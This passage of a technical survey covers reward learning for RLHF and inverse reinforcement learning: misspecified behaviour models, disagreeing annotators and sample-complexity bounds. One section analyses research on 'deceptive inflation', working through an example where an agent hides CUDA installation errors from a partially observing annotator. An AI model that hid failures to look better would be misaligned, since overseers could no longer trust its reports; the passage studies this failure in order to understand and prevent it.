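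The argument needs a programming language in which short programs can negate a function or find a maximum. This premise seems easy to grant, although someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every rival is enormous. A more doubtful premise is that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support this premise but do not prove it. They point out that an accurate planner has to account for how strong each bias is, for instance why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and within one person over time, so the true pair seems to contain information that the behaviour does not. The mirror-image result does not depend on the premise about complexity, because even if the true pair were the simplest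 of all, its opposite would be about as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about people, plus enough data, will suffice. They call these assumptions normative because behaviour alone cannot supply them. One modest assumption is that people choose the best action more often than any other. This excludes the mirror image. A theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) implies that the assumption is also enough to find an optimal policy, since a learner that wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality still gets the optimal policies right if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

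This assumption adds almost nothing to imitation. If the most frequent action is always the best one, the learner can copy it and doesn't need a reward function. The assumption implies that the smoker, who smokes every evening, ought to smoke. A reward function would be more useful in a new environment, but there the ambiguity described in the previous section returns.

An assumption that handles the smoker has to give some behaviour more weight than the rest, such as considered statements over evening habits. It also needs exceptions, such as for things people say to please their doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, and infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A language model trained on human writing has probably picked up many of these. That might make the normative assumption short to state, but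 the theorem would still hold, because telling a system to rely on such judgements is itself a normative assumption. Whether the model's version of these shared assumptions is accurate enough to optimize is an empirical question.

### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, using a model of how the two are related. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to an error if every reward that fits the data under the wrong model is equivalent to the true reward. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

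| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour that takes every action sometimes and optimal actions most often | A wrong noise level α |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is out of reach even without errors |

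None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate need not give nearly the right reward. Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would, and thought the problem might come from demanding an exact answer. The 2024 paper uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

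For example, suppose a person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 0, or take a detour that gives a reward of a on the first step and b on the second. The detour is worth a + γb, where γ is the discount factor. The person's discount factor is 0.95 and the detour is worth 0.5 to them, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.96. It can fit the person's choices with a = −95.5 and b = 100, since −95.5 + 0.96 × 100 = 0.5. At the person's real discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth −0.5, so the learned reward wrongly favours going straight.

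This example needs rewards 200 times as large as the preference they explain. If the learner knew that no reward exceeded 10 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate could shift the detour's value by at most 0.1, and the advice would be right. So the theorem is about the worst case over all reward functions, and bounded rewards can make small errors harmless in short tasks. In long tasks the errors can add up. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but point out that the true reward must then satisfy the restriction.

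Errors about the environment have a similar effect, for the reason the courier example showed. Skalse and Abate prove the same limit of 0.5 for any error in the transition probabilities, however small.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose one person values tea 0.01 above coffee and another values it 0.01 below. With α = 1, they choose tea 50.25% and 49.75% of the time, and it takes about 160,000 observations of either person for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. The distance between rewards does not depend on how much people care, so confusing these two people counts as a total failure. I would worry less about this result than about the other two, since confusing people who barely care does them little harm.

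Requiring a minimum reward size does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward large without strengthening the preferences it represents.

Nobody has finished the corresponding analysis for comparisons. For deterministic environments where annotators compare only possible trajectories, Skalse expects that the ranking of policies would stay correct if the model of the annotators had the wrong noise level, but not if it had any other error. The proof would closely follow the one for Boltzmann rationality. The general case needs more work.

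A wrong noise model can lead a learner to choose the worse option. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and annotators' errors follow a normal distribution instead of the logistic one that Bradley-Terry assumes. Annotators prefer the second outcome to the first 84.1% of the time, and the third to the first 99.87% of the time. A learner that fits Bradley-Terry to these two rates, with the first reward fixed at 0, infers rewards of about 1.7 and 6.6 for the other two. It then favours a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, over the certain middle outcome, because it calculates their expected rewards as 2.0 and 1.7. The true expected rewards are 0.9 for the gamble and 1 for the middle outcome.

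### An overseer who sees only part of what happened

When a language model searches the web or runs commands, the user often sees only some of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an annotator who sees observations o of a run and forms a belief B(s|o), a probability for each sequence of states s that might have occurred. The annotator's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with expected returns under this belief instead of actual returns.

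Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if the annotator had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited data RLHF maximizes J_obs(π), the average return that the annotator believes π to have earned. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the annotator overestimates the return, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

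If the policy that RLHF selects isn't truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy doesn't maximise J_obs, then the selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one. By simple arithmetic, it must also have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better and people overestimate it more, though "deceptive" here doesn't imply intent. They call the second overjustification, where the policy sacrifices true return so that people underestimate it less. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting showing that they did last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

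In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can either leave errors in the log or hide them. Installing only the drivers gives a return of 1, and installing CUDA as well gives 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the return is −4 if the error is logged and −5 if it is hidden. When the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure, and the annotator assigns some probability to a hidden failure. The table shows two settings.

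| Policy | CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%: true return | Apparent return | CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%: true return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, because the annotator values a silent log at −2 on average and a visible failure at −4. RLHF would stop favouring this policy only if the annotator thought the probability that a silent log hides a failure was above 5/6. In the second setting, the best policy is to stop, but the annotator interprets the resulting silence as a hidden failure. RLHF therefore produces overjustification by selecting a policy that attempts the task with errors visible, even though the attempt usually fails.

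The problem would disappear if annotators knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, since J_obs would then equal J. A more realistic remedy is to tell the learner what the annotator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the learner knows these beliefs, B, exactly, comparisons determine the return function up to an added constant and an added function G′, where G′ can be produced by some reward function and averages to zero under the annotator's belief for every possible observation. They call the set of such functions the ambiguity.

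The ambiguity is dangerous in the CUDA example because a learner with a perfect model of the annotator may still conclude that hiding errors is good. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. If the annotator considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for success with hidden errors and subtracting 100 from the reward for success with logged errors changes none of the annotator's comparisons.

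Lang and colleagues ran four simulated settings of this kind. Standard RLHF failed to find the optimal policy in all four, while the version given the annotator's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the data also left ambiguity in that setting.

If B leaves no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than the results on discount rates, where some ambiguity always remains for an error to act on. But the bound on the errors in the returns contains a factor that becomes very large when B is close to leaving ambiguity, so the errors in B may have to be very small to guarantee accurate returns.

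Because nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a computer system, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is correct. Each trajectory ξ has a vector λ(ξ) of true feature strengths, and each observation o gives the evaluator a vector ε(o) of believed strengths. The true return is λ(ξ)·R and the evaluator's score is ε(o)·R, with the same unknown weights R. When nothing else is known about R, the scores determine all returns if and only if every λ(ξ) is a linear combination of the vectors ε(o). Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete.

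Completeness does not require the evaluator's beliefs to be true. Suppose the features are "correct" and "tested", and an evaluator believes that one program has strengths (0.8, 0.2) and another (0.4, 0.6), and scores them 8.4 and 5.2. Solving the two equations gives weights of 10 and 2, so a program that is tested but incorrect is worth 2, whatever the evaluator believes about it. If the evaluator's beliefs had been (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2), the second equation would have been half the first, and the scores would not have determined the weights.

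This relies on knowing both the features and the evaluator's beliefs about them, and on numerical scores without noise. Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by proving that a different belief model also works if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true one allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, hoping that a linear map can convert these into the features people use. This is a proposal for experiments, and it requires the map to represent the evaluator's mistakes accurately as well as the world.

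### Rewards over states that nobody observes

UK AISI asks under what conditions the available data can identify a reward that depends on hidden states of the world, such as suffering or biodiversity, and how much data this requires. If the data cannot identify the reward, it asks whether we can still find lower and upper bounds tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

In their work on partial observation, Lang and colleagues answer the first part for a related problem. They give an exact condition for finite environments, which is that the ambiguity contains only zero. But their policy sees the full state, and only the annotator's view is limited. In UK AISI's version, the agent also sees only observations, so it would have to infer both the hidden state and what people think of that state.

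Neither paper answers the second part. Lang and colleagues assume that the learner knows every choice probability exactly, and Lang and Forré assume that it knows every score. The bound for small errors in B suggests that the amount of data needed would depend heavily on how close the beliefs come to leaving some ambiguity, but it does not give a sample size.

Lazzati and Metelli's method, which takes the worst case over all rewards that fit the feedback, is a start on the third part. In the CUDA example, a successful installation adds 10 to the return, and the data determine only that the rewards for the two kinds of success average 10. If no reward can exceed 20, each of the two lies between 0 and 20. These bounds are valid but too wide to rule out hiding errors. Without some limit on rewards there would be no bounds, because adding any multiple of an ambiguous function to a reward that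 fits the feedback gives another that fits it.

### People who disagree

The results so far assume one person, or many who want the same thing. Lang and colleagues suggest this assumption can be reasonable when annotators apply a common written standard, such as a developer's specification of how its model should behave. Otherwise, pooled comparisons mix different people's preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 what a reward model learns from such a mixture. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, the sum of a response's win rates against each of the others. The reason is short. At the maximum of the likelihood, the fitted scores r satisfy

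Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ P(i preferred to j)

for every response i, where the sums run over the other responses. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, and the right side is the Borda count, so the two orders agree.

In this example, three groups of annotators compare responses X, Y and Z, and each annotator always chooses according to their group's order. The last two columns give two sets of rewards that could produce these orders.

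| Group | Share | Order, best first | Rewards of X, Y, Z: case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | X, Y, Z | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 |
| Second | 35% | Y, Z, X | 0, 1, 0.1 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 |
| Third | 20% | Z, X, Y | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.9, 0, 1 |

In the pooled data, 65% prefer X to Y, 80% prefer Y to Z, and 55% prefer Z to X. The Borda counts are 1.10 for X, 1.15 for Y and 0.75 for Z, so the reward model ranks Y first. It predicts that 48% of annotators prefer X to Y, although 65% do. If the developers had left Z out of the comparisons, X would have come first by a wide margin.

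In case 1, Y is the best response, with an average reward of about 0.76 against 0.55 for X. In case 2, Y is the worst, with about 0.40 against 0.91 for X. Both cases produce exactly the same comparisons, so no method that uses only these data can get both right.

Noise in a single annotator's choices helps reveal how strongly they prefer one response to another, but it helps less in a mixed population. Suppose each user has rewards between 0 and 1 and prefers one response to another with probability σ(k · difference in reward), with k = 10. For 31% of users, response A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 69%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.1. B wins 50.4% of the pooled comparisons, so a policy trained without a KL penalty always gives B. This yields an average reward of 0.069, while always giving A would yield 0.31, about 4.5 times as much. As the second group's reward from B shrinks,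 with the group sizes adjusted to keep B's share of comparisons just above half, this ratio approaches k/2.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average reward and the average reward the method achieves. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2 when k is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pooled comparisons, achieves this bound. RLHF has a distortion of at least about k even without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in k or be unbounded, depending on which pairs annotators compare.

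Recording who gave each answer recovers some of the information that pooling loses. If every annotator in the three-group example made all three comparisons, the data would show the three orders and the size of each group, but not whether case 1 or case 2 is true.

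## Sample complexity: how many comparisons are enough

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and unlimited comparisons would identify the reward up to harmless changes. A learner with a finite number of comparisons still makes errors because the annotators' answers are partly random. The theorems in this section bound those errors, and most of the bounds depend at least as much on which responses the data contain as on the number of comparisons.

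### Linear rewards

The simplest theorem is in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). It assumes that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists d known features of a prompt x and response y, and θ lists their unknown weights. For a language model, φ could be the pretrained network with its last layer removed. The learner fits θ to n comparisons by maximum likelihood.

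For each pair in the data, the fitted weights predict a reward gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error of these predicted gaps is at most

(c/κ) · √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here c is a constant and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the reward gaps that can occur. As the weights move away from their true values, the average log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least κ times the squared error in the predicted gaps. Randomness in the answers gives the log-likelihood a slope at the true weights, typically of about √(d/n). The fitted weights must be at least as likely as the true ones, so κ · error² can't exceed about √(d/n) · error. Dividing by κ · error gives the bound.

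The error in this theorem is averaged over pairs in the data, and the error on other pairs can be much larger. Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and length. Of 10,000 comparisons, 9,900 are between responses that differ by one unit of accuracy, and 100 are between responses that differ by one unit of length. When reward gaps are near zero, estimating a feature's weight from m comparisons gives a standard error of about 2/√m, which is 0.02 for accuracy and 0.2 for length. If training then makes responses ten units longer, the predicted change in reward has a standard error of 2.

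### When the policy trusts the fitted reward

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows that a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward can do badly however large n is. There are four responses, and the true weights on their two features are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature, included only to meet a technical condition, is zero for every response.) The data contain n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C.

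| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C | Fitted reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The many comparisons of A with B determine the second weight accurately, but only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first. B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, no comparison favors C over B, so the fit pushes the first weight to the largest value allowed, about 1.4. The policy then picks A, which is worse than D by 1. For large n, the expected loss is therefore about 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B do not reduce it.

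A pessimistic policy avoids this by subtracting a penalty from each fitted reward. The learner builds a confidence set of all weights close enough to the fitted ones that the theorem does not rule them out, then scores each policy by its worst value over this set. Comparisons reveal only differences, so the learner measures values relative to a baseline, here response C. The last column of the table uses n = 10,000 and a penalty of 3/√m for a weight that m comparisons determine. The penalty is about 3 for A and B and 0.03 for D, so the policy picks D. With fewer than about 900 comparisons, it would pick C and lose 0.1.

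The general guarantee follows from a short chain of inequalities. With probability at least 1 − δ the true weights lie in the confidence set, and then no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy is therefore worth at least its own score, which is at least the score of the optimal policy, which is at least the optimal policy's true value minus twice its penalty. The loss is at most

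(2c/κ) · √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) · Λ,

where Λ measures how poorly the data cover the average features of the optimal policy's responses. In the example Λ is about 1 for D and would be about √n for A. The data only need to cover one good policy, and they can leave bad responses such as A almost unexplored. One can also replace the optimal policy with any other policy that the data cover, and the learner is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as that one.

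In the example, B and C are compared only once, however large n is. Something similar happens with language models, which have so many possible responses that some will appear only once in a dataset of any size. Zhu and colleagues also point out that their method can't be applied directly when the reward is a neural network, and that the KL penalty in RLHF may roughly substitute for it by keeping the policy near responses that the data cover.

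Coverage also matters when rewards are not linear. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the error in a reward model's estimate of a trained policy's average reward is at most the model's root-mean-square error on the training distribution times a coverage coefficient. If prompts come from the same distribution in training and deployment, the squared coefficient is the average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))² over the reference policy's responses. In the earlier example, where training raises a response's probability from one in a thousand to one half, the coefficient is about 15.8. If the reward model is perfect except that it scores this response 1 instead of 0, its root-mean-square error in training is √0.001, or about 0.032, and the bound is 0.5. The reward model overestimates the trained policy's average reward by exactly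 0.5, so the bound can be tight.

### Large reward gaps

The factor 1/κ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. A single comparison between responses whose true reward gap is t carries information σ′(t) = 1/(2 + eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) about that gap. This is 1/4 at a gap of 0 and about 1/150 at a gap of 5. Compared with a gap of 0, one comparison carries about 1/38 as much information at a gap of 5 and about 1/5,500 as much at a gap of 10. The information shrinks because the result becomes predictable. At a gap of 5, the response with the higher reward already wins 99.3% of the time.

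The theorem's sample size grows with 1/κ², so raising the largest gap from 0 to 5 multiplies it by about 1,400. If it grew with 1/κ, the factor would be about 38. Some of the increase is an artefact of the proof, which treats every answer as if it were a coin toss, even though answers about large gaps are nearly certain and add little noise.

The figure of 38 holds for that pair, but a learner often doesn't need to measure large gaps. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and a bad one has a reward of 0. The good responses beat the bad one 99.33% and 99.75% of the time. To separate these two rates by two standard errors, a learner needs about 2,050 comparisons between each good response and the bad one, or 4,100 in total. If annotators compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and 15 comparisons are enough.

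*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into an algorithm for online RLHF, where developers collect new comparisons during training. Many earlier methods compare the current policy's response with one from the reference policy or another weaker policy. As the current policy improves, it wins nearly every time, and the comparisons stop being useful for improving it further. Every earlier sample bound for online RLHF grew exponentially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues, who proved one of these bounds in 2024, conjectured that this exponential growth might be unavoidable.

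The new algorithm, SE-POPO, refutes the conjecture. It works in intervals, and in each interval one fixed policy supplies the second response of every pair. The learner looks for a policy that beats this opponent as often as possible, with a bonus for policies that might beat it more often than the data show so far. The policy it finds becomes the opponent for the next interval. The proof depends on a lemma about a response y, an opponent's response y′ and the best response y*. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

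r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where R is the reward range. Win rates can therefore stand in for rewards until the policy has clearly outgrown its opponent, at which point the algorithm replaces the opponent. The resulting sample size is polynomial in R. The subroutine needs only a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In experiments with language models, SE-POPO outperformed methods with and without deliberate exploration.

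### Asking only when it is necessary

Exploration can also correct poor coverage. Zhu and colleagues note that their bound suggests comparing the responses whose difference in features is least covered by the existing data. In the example with accuracy and length, this rule would soon balance the two kinds of pair, and 5,000 comparisons of each would bring both standard errors to 0.028.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reduce preference-based learning to ordinary reinforcement learning. They put an interface between the annotators and a standard algorithm that requires numerical rewards. The interface keeps the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a run, the interface checks whether these functions all give nearly the same difference in reward between the run and a fixed baseline run. If they do,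 it returns that difference without asking the annotators. Otherwise it has annotators compare the run with the baseline many times, converts the win rate into a reward gap, and discards the functions that don't fit that gap.

The algorithm then needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how long the algorithm trains. For S states, A actions and H steps, with comparisons of single steps, the bounds are about H³SA/ε² runs and H²S²A²/(κ²ε²) comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is about 130 comparisons per run, so preference feedback can require a great deal of human work even though it may make the learning problem no harder in principle.

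This method also depends on the slope κ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor 1/κ² is about 26 when annotators compare single steps, but about 485 million when they compare ten-step runs, whose returns can differ by 10. The fixed baseline comes from a random policy, the kind of weak opponent that SE-POPO replaces. Wang and colleagues also show that some assumption about the slope is necessary. The data may not determine the optimal policy if the learner doesn't know the function that turns reward gaps into win rates, even when there are only two candidates for it.

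### Faster rates under a KL penalty

In the results so far, halving the error ε requires four times as many comparisons, because statistical errors shrink as 1/√n and the loss is proportional to them. A KL penalty changes this relationship. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and the learner misestimates their reward gap by e. Without a penalty, the learner may choose the wrong response and lose up to e in reward. With a penalty of strength β, the policy varies smoothly with the estimated gap, and the penalized objective is flat at its maximum, so small deviations reduce it very little, and the loss is at most e²/(8β).

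The loss is now quadratic in an error that shrinks as 1/√n, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. With β = 0.1, a target of ε = 0.001, and gaps near zero, the learner needs about 5,000 comparisons, compared with about 4 million without the penalty.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to prove a rate of 1/ε in this setting. Earlier analyses included the penalty but used techniques that ignored its curvature, and so obtained 1/ε². Their method collects some labels on the reference policy's responses, fits an intermediate policy, and collects the rest on that policy's responses. The sample size is about

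max{D²/β², 1/(βε)} · ln N,

where N is the number of candidate rewards needed to approximate every reward in the class to within a small error. The coverage coefficient D² compares how much two candidate rewards can differ on a single response with how much they differ on average over the reference policy's responses. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0005, the two terms are 10,000 and 20,000. Earlier bounds multiplied the coverage by the rate, which would give 2 million.

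The comparison between 5,000 and 4 million is a little misleading, because ε measures different things. Under the penalty, ε is the distance from the best penalized policy, which does not maximize the true reward. With a reward gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, as in the first section, that policy still gives the worse response 12% of the time and so loses 0.024 of true reward, however much data the learner has. Coming within ε of the highest true reward requires a β roughly proportional to ε, which turns 1/(βε) back into 1/ε². If β is very large, the untrained reference policy is already nearly optimal for the penalized objective. Developers do optimize that objective, but they include the penalty mainly because they do not trust the reward model, rather than because they value staying close to the reference policy.

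### Greedy sampling

The penalty also makes it safer to trust the fitted reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an online learner that uses neither pessimism nor an exploration bonus. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, observes which the annotator prefers, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and adopts the optimal policy for the fitted reward. Its total regret over T rounds grows as ln T, whereas the standard lower bound without a penalty is √T. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, √T grows tenfold, while ln T grows by 50%. With a fixed dataset that covers the optimal policy, the same approach needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε.

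Comparisons of the reference policy's responses can be enough because the penalty keeps the learned policy close to the reference. The penalized policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The reference policy's responses therefore cover every policy the learner might adopt. The same guarantee holds for arbitrary preferences, including cyclic ones, if regret is measured against an equilibrium policy that no other policy beats.

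But the factor e^(1/β) also multiplies the regret bound. It is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. Wu and colleagues also assume that the true preference model belongs to a known finite class. Because their rewards lie between 0 and 1, no annotator is ever more than 73% likely to prefer one response to another. This limit is why sampling from the reference policy does not cause the problems here that it causes when reward gaps are large.

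The large factor reflects a real danger when the dataset is fixed. Suppose the reference policy gives a decent response, rated 0.5, half the time. The other half of the time, it picks uniformly from 10,000 other responses, and each rating of one of these is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In a dataset of 10,000 rated responses, about 300 of these rare responses have only ratings of 1, usually because they were rated once and happened to get a 1. At β = 1, a policy optimized for the average ratings in the dataset gives one of those 300 responses about 3% of the time. At β = 0.05, it does so more than 99% of the time, and its true average reward falls to 0.1.

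### Sequential problems

Two papers of November 2026 extend the fast rates to processes with many steps and random transitions. In Liu (2026), *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, the learner knows the rewards and can request a sample of what happens after any action in any state. There are K pairs of a state and an action, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter under discount factor γ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples that is both enough and necessary is

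KH³ / (ε · max{ε, β}).

This is the fast rate when ε is below β and the slow rate when ε is above it. The best earlier guarantee for the fast rate grew as H⁵. The method estimates the transition probabilities from the samples, then computes the penalized policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The factor H³ arises because an agent can return about H times to a state whose transitions the learner has estimated wrongly, and the error counts each time. If no run can visit an uncertain state twice, the long-run loss grows only as H².

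When a language model writes a response, every transition is known, so this theorem leaves nothing to learn. It is more relevant to agents that take actions whose results are uncertain, such as running a command or asking a user a question.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studies learning from a fixed dataset instead of sampling on request. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of how often the optimal penalized policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. When ε is small, every method needs about KCH³/(ε · max{ε, β}) samples on some problems with C ≥ 4. A pessimistic method achieves this rate if β is at least 1.4H. For smaller β, the general guarantee grows as H⁴, but it improves to H³ once every relevant pair has enough samples.

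The condition β ≥ 1.4H is restrictive. With rewards between 0 and 1, it means that the optimal policy makes no action in any state more than about twice as likely as the reference policy does, which would exclude training that aims to change behaviour substantially. Under the same condition, Liu proves that the pessimistic method learns from data collected by the reference policy without a separate coverage assumption, with a sample size polynomial in 1/ε. Trusting the estimates is optimal when the learner can sample any state, but Liu proves that it can fail on data from the reference policy when β is small and many actions are rare, much as in the example with lucky ratings.

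The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in δ and the sample size.

| Setting | Samples that are enough | Samples that are necessary | Where the bounds match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rewards, fixed comparisons, no penalty (Zhu and colleagues) | dΛ²/(κ²ε²) | dΛ²/ε² | When reward gaps are bounded by a constant |
| Single responses with a KL penalty (Zhao and colleagues) | max{D²/β², 1/(βε)} · ln N | min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} · ln N | For sufficiently small ε |
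| Many steps with a KL penalty, sampling on request (Liu) | KH³/(ε · max{ε, β}) | The same | For ε up to about the smaller of H and H²/β |
| Many steps with a KL penalty, fixed data (Liu) | KCH³/(βε), if β ≥ 1.4H | KCH³/(ε · max{ε, β}) | For β ≥ 1.4H and small ε |

### Learning from behaviour instead of comparisons

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves lower bounds for a learner who knows the expert's policy exactly, can sample any transition, and wants to find every reward that would explain the policy. With S states, A actions and H steps, reaching error ε takes at least about H³S²A/ε² samples for moderate confidence, and H³SA · ln(1/δ)/ε² when the allowed failure probability δ is very small. All of these samples go toward learning how the environment works, since the expert's policy is already known. The first bound contains S² because the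 learner needs the full distribution over next states, whereas planning for one known reward requires only an average over that distribution. An earlier lower bound, in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021), was of order S ln S.

Zhu and colleagues gave the first upper bound on the sample size needed for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the expert chooses among whole trajectories with probabilities that rise exponentially with return. The bound includes the square of the number of possible trajectories. Ten successive yes-or-no choices give 1,024 trajectories, so the square is about a million. They expect a better analysis could reduce this.

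### What the counts assume about human labels

The theorems about comparisons assume that each answer is an independent draw with known noise. Wang and colleagues' interface relies heavily on this assumption, since it has annotators compare the same two runs many times. One person answering the same question a hundred times doesn't provide a hundred independent answers. A hundred different people might, but the learner would then treat their differing preferences as noise. Independence also fails if all annotators share a mistake. If a written guideline leads everyone to overvalue length by the same amount, the fitted weight settles on the wrong value while its standard error keeps shrinking as 2/√m.

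Some of the sharpest results don't involve comparisons. Liu's learners know the rewards or observe them with noise. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, also assume that the learner can see true rewards. They prove that the loss falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, if the rewards are linear and the prompts gradually cover the space of features. They argue that the stricter coverage assumptions in earlier work rarely hold when there are many features.

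The theory is more useful for deciding how to divide a budget than how large it should be. Tang and colleagues distinguish the error caused by having few prompts from the error caused by having few responses per prompt. For a policy fixed in advance, with β = 0.1, log-ratios clipped at 5 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.037 with 10,000 prompts and 16 responses to each. It is at most 0.015 if the same 160,000 responses are spread over 160,000 prompts. More responses per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts, although new prompts may cost more to collect.

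The bounds are too loose to predict how much data is needed in total. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to rankings that developers split into pairs, as OpenAI did, with n as the number of rankings. If the unknown constant and the coverage factor are both 1 and the target loss is 0.5, the formula gives about 370 million rankings for 4,096 features and reward gaps of up to 5. But Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful responses usually occupy far fewer dimensions. With 50 dimensions and gaps near zero, the same formula gives 3,200 rankings.

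## Which classes of reward functions can be learned at all

The sample sizes in the previous section apply to particular classes of reward functions, such as linear ones or the members of a finite list. A more basic question is which classes a learner can learn from any finite amount of data. Learning theorists like to answer such questions with a dimension, a single number that depends only on the class and is finite exactly when the class is learnable. (A later section describes one for debates.)

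These results are modelled on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which applies to rules that answer yes or no. A class shatters a set of examples if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some rule in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules "accept a response if it has fewer than n words", one for each n, have dimension 1, because none of them accepts a response and rejects a shorter one. If a rule may accept any set of lengths, the dimension is infinite.

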